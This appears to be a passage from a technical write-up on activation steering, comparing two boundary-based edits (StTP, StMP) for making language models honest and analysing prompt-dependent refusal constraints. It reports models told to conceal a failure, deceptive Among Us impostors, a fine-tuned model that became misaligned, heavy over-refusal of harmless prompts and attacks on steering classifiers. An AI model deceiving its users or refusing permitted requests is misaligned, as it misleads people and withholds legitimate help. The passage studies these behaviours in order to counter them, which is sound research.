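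### Editing only the tokens below a boundary

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use half-spaces to decide which tokens to edit. They train a linear probe on honest and dishonest answers and scale its weights to a vector v of length one. An activation's score is v·x, and m is the score at the probe's boundary. Both of their methods leave activations at or above the boundary alone. Below it, they compute

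StTP: x′ = x + (s − v·x)v

StMP: x′ = x + 2α(m − v·x)v

StTP moves every activation below the boundary to the same target score s, which is α standard deviations above the average score for honest answers. StMP moves each activation by a multiple of its distance below the boundary. With α = ½, StMP would be the ordinary projection from Section 2, and with α = 1 it reflects the activation across the boundary.

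The settings that worked best went well past the boundary. For honesty, StMP used α = 4, which makes the edit eight times as long as the projection, and StTP's target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. The standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Herbster and colleagues didn't test StMP with α below 1, so their results don't show whether stopping at the boundary would have been enough.

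In the main test, a system prompt told the model to conceal a failure, and a judge model scored the honesty of its answers from 0 to 100. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, under the same steering.

| Method | Honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 31 | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 80 | about 69% |
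| StTP | 77 | 66 | 65.8% |
| StMP | 62 | 54 | 78.9% |

With an honest system prompt, the unsteered models scored 93 and 94. StMP preserved Llama's knowledge best but restored the least honesty. StTP lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by about 16 points, slightly more than the fixed vector did, even though it skips tokens already above the boundary. Herbster and colleagues found that many tokens in ordinary Llama prompts fall below the honesty boundary, so StTP moves them all the way to the target. StMP does less damage to a token just below the boundary because that token's shortfall is small. On Qwen, StTP changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points.

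In the social deduction game Among Us, steering the two impostors toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. But StTP lowered Llama's MMLU results, so the impostors may also have played worse. The StMP figure is therefore better evidence of the effect of honesty.

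Most of the honesty gain came from editing the prompt's tokens. When the program edited only the answer's tokens, honesty on Llama reached just 42 with either method. Constraints on generated tokens alone may therefore be too weak to overcome a harmful instruction in the prompt.

Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Steering this model toward honesty cut its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with StTP and to 20.8% with StMP. They did not steer for honesty and harmlessness together, and they did not measure over-refusal.

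### Regions that depend on the prompt

A fixed constraint on refusal applies to every prompt, so one that requires a refusal score of at least 1 pushes the model to refuse a request for a recipe as well as a request to write malware. Neither a more accurate probe nor convexity would fix this. It may partly explain why BarrierSteer, at high strength, refused about three quarters of harmless prompts. StTP's losses on Llama are a similar problem for honesty, since a boundary between honest and dishonest answers has little relevance to an exam question, where the model has nothing to hide.

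Suppose a model's activations are scored along two perpendicular directions, one for how harmful the request is and one for how strongly the model leans toward refusing. If the harm score is zero or more, the refusal score should be at least 1. Otherwise it should be at most −1. With the harm score written first, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both acceptable, but their midpoint (0, 0) is not. The acceptable region is therefore not convex, although it consists of two convex pieces.

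Projecting onto the whole region would also fail dangerously. At an activation of (0.1, −1), for example, the request is slightly harmful and the model is about to answer it. Raising the refusal score to 1 takes an edit of 2 units, while lowering the harm score to just below zero takes only about 0.1. The shortest edit would therefore make the request look harmless and let the model answer it.

A program can avoid this by choosing the piece from the unedited prompt p before it computes any edit. The problem becomes

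minimize ‖y − x‖ subject to wᵢ·y ≥ bᵢ(p) for i = 1, …, k

An upper limit on a score can be written in the same form by reversing the signs of the weights, and the program can drop a constraint that doesn't apply to the prompt. Once p is fixed, every threshold is a number, so the problem at each token is again convex and has a unique nearest point if the constraints are compatible. The methods from Section 2 work unchanged, and the program can keep the same Gram matrix if only the thresholds depend on the prompt.

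The edit can still change the harm score if the harm and refusal directions overlap, and later layers may use that score. Adding the equation u·y = u·x, where u is the harm direction, keeps the score fixed and the problem convex, but makes the edit longer. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, raising the refusal score by 1 while holding the harm score fixed requires an edit of length 1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67 instead of 1.

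For a rule that changes gradually, one fixed convex region may be enough. An engineer could require the refusal score to stay close to the harm score, which defines a tilted slab. In the simplest case, the two scores must be equal. Ordinary projection would then move an activation with harm score 1 and refusal score −1 to (0, 0), and half of that correction comes from lowering the harm score. With the extra equation, which keeps the harm score fixed, projection moves the activation to (1, 1) instead. A fixed region only works if the right amount of refusal rises roughly linearly with the harm score.

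When a classifier chooses the region from the prompt, the result depends on the classifier's decision. If the classifier is unsure, the program can't enforce both regions as a precaution, because no refusal score is both at least 1 and at most −1. Attackers can also target the classifier, as the AIM results for CAST suggest.

Even a low false-alarm rate can lead to many wrong refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a classifier catches every harmful request and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the program will push the model to refuse about five harmless requests for every harmful one, even if it computes every projection exactly.
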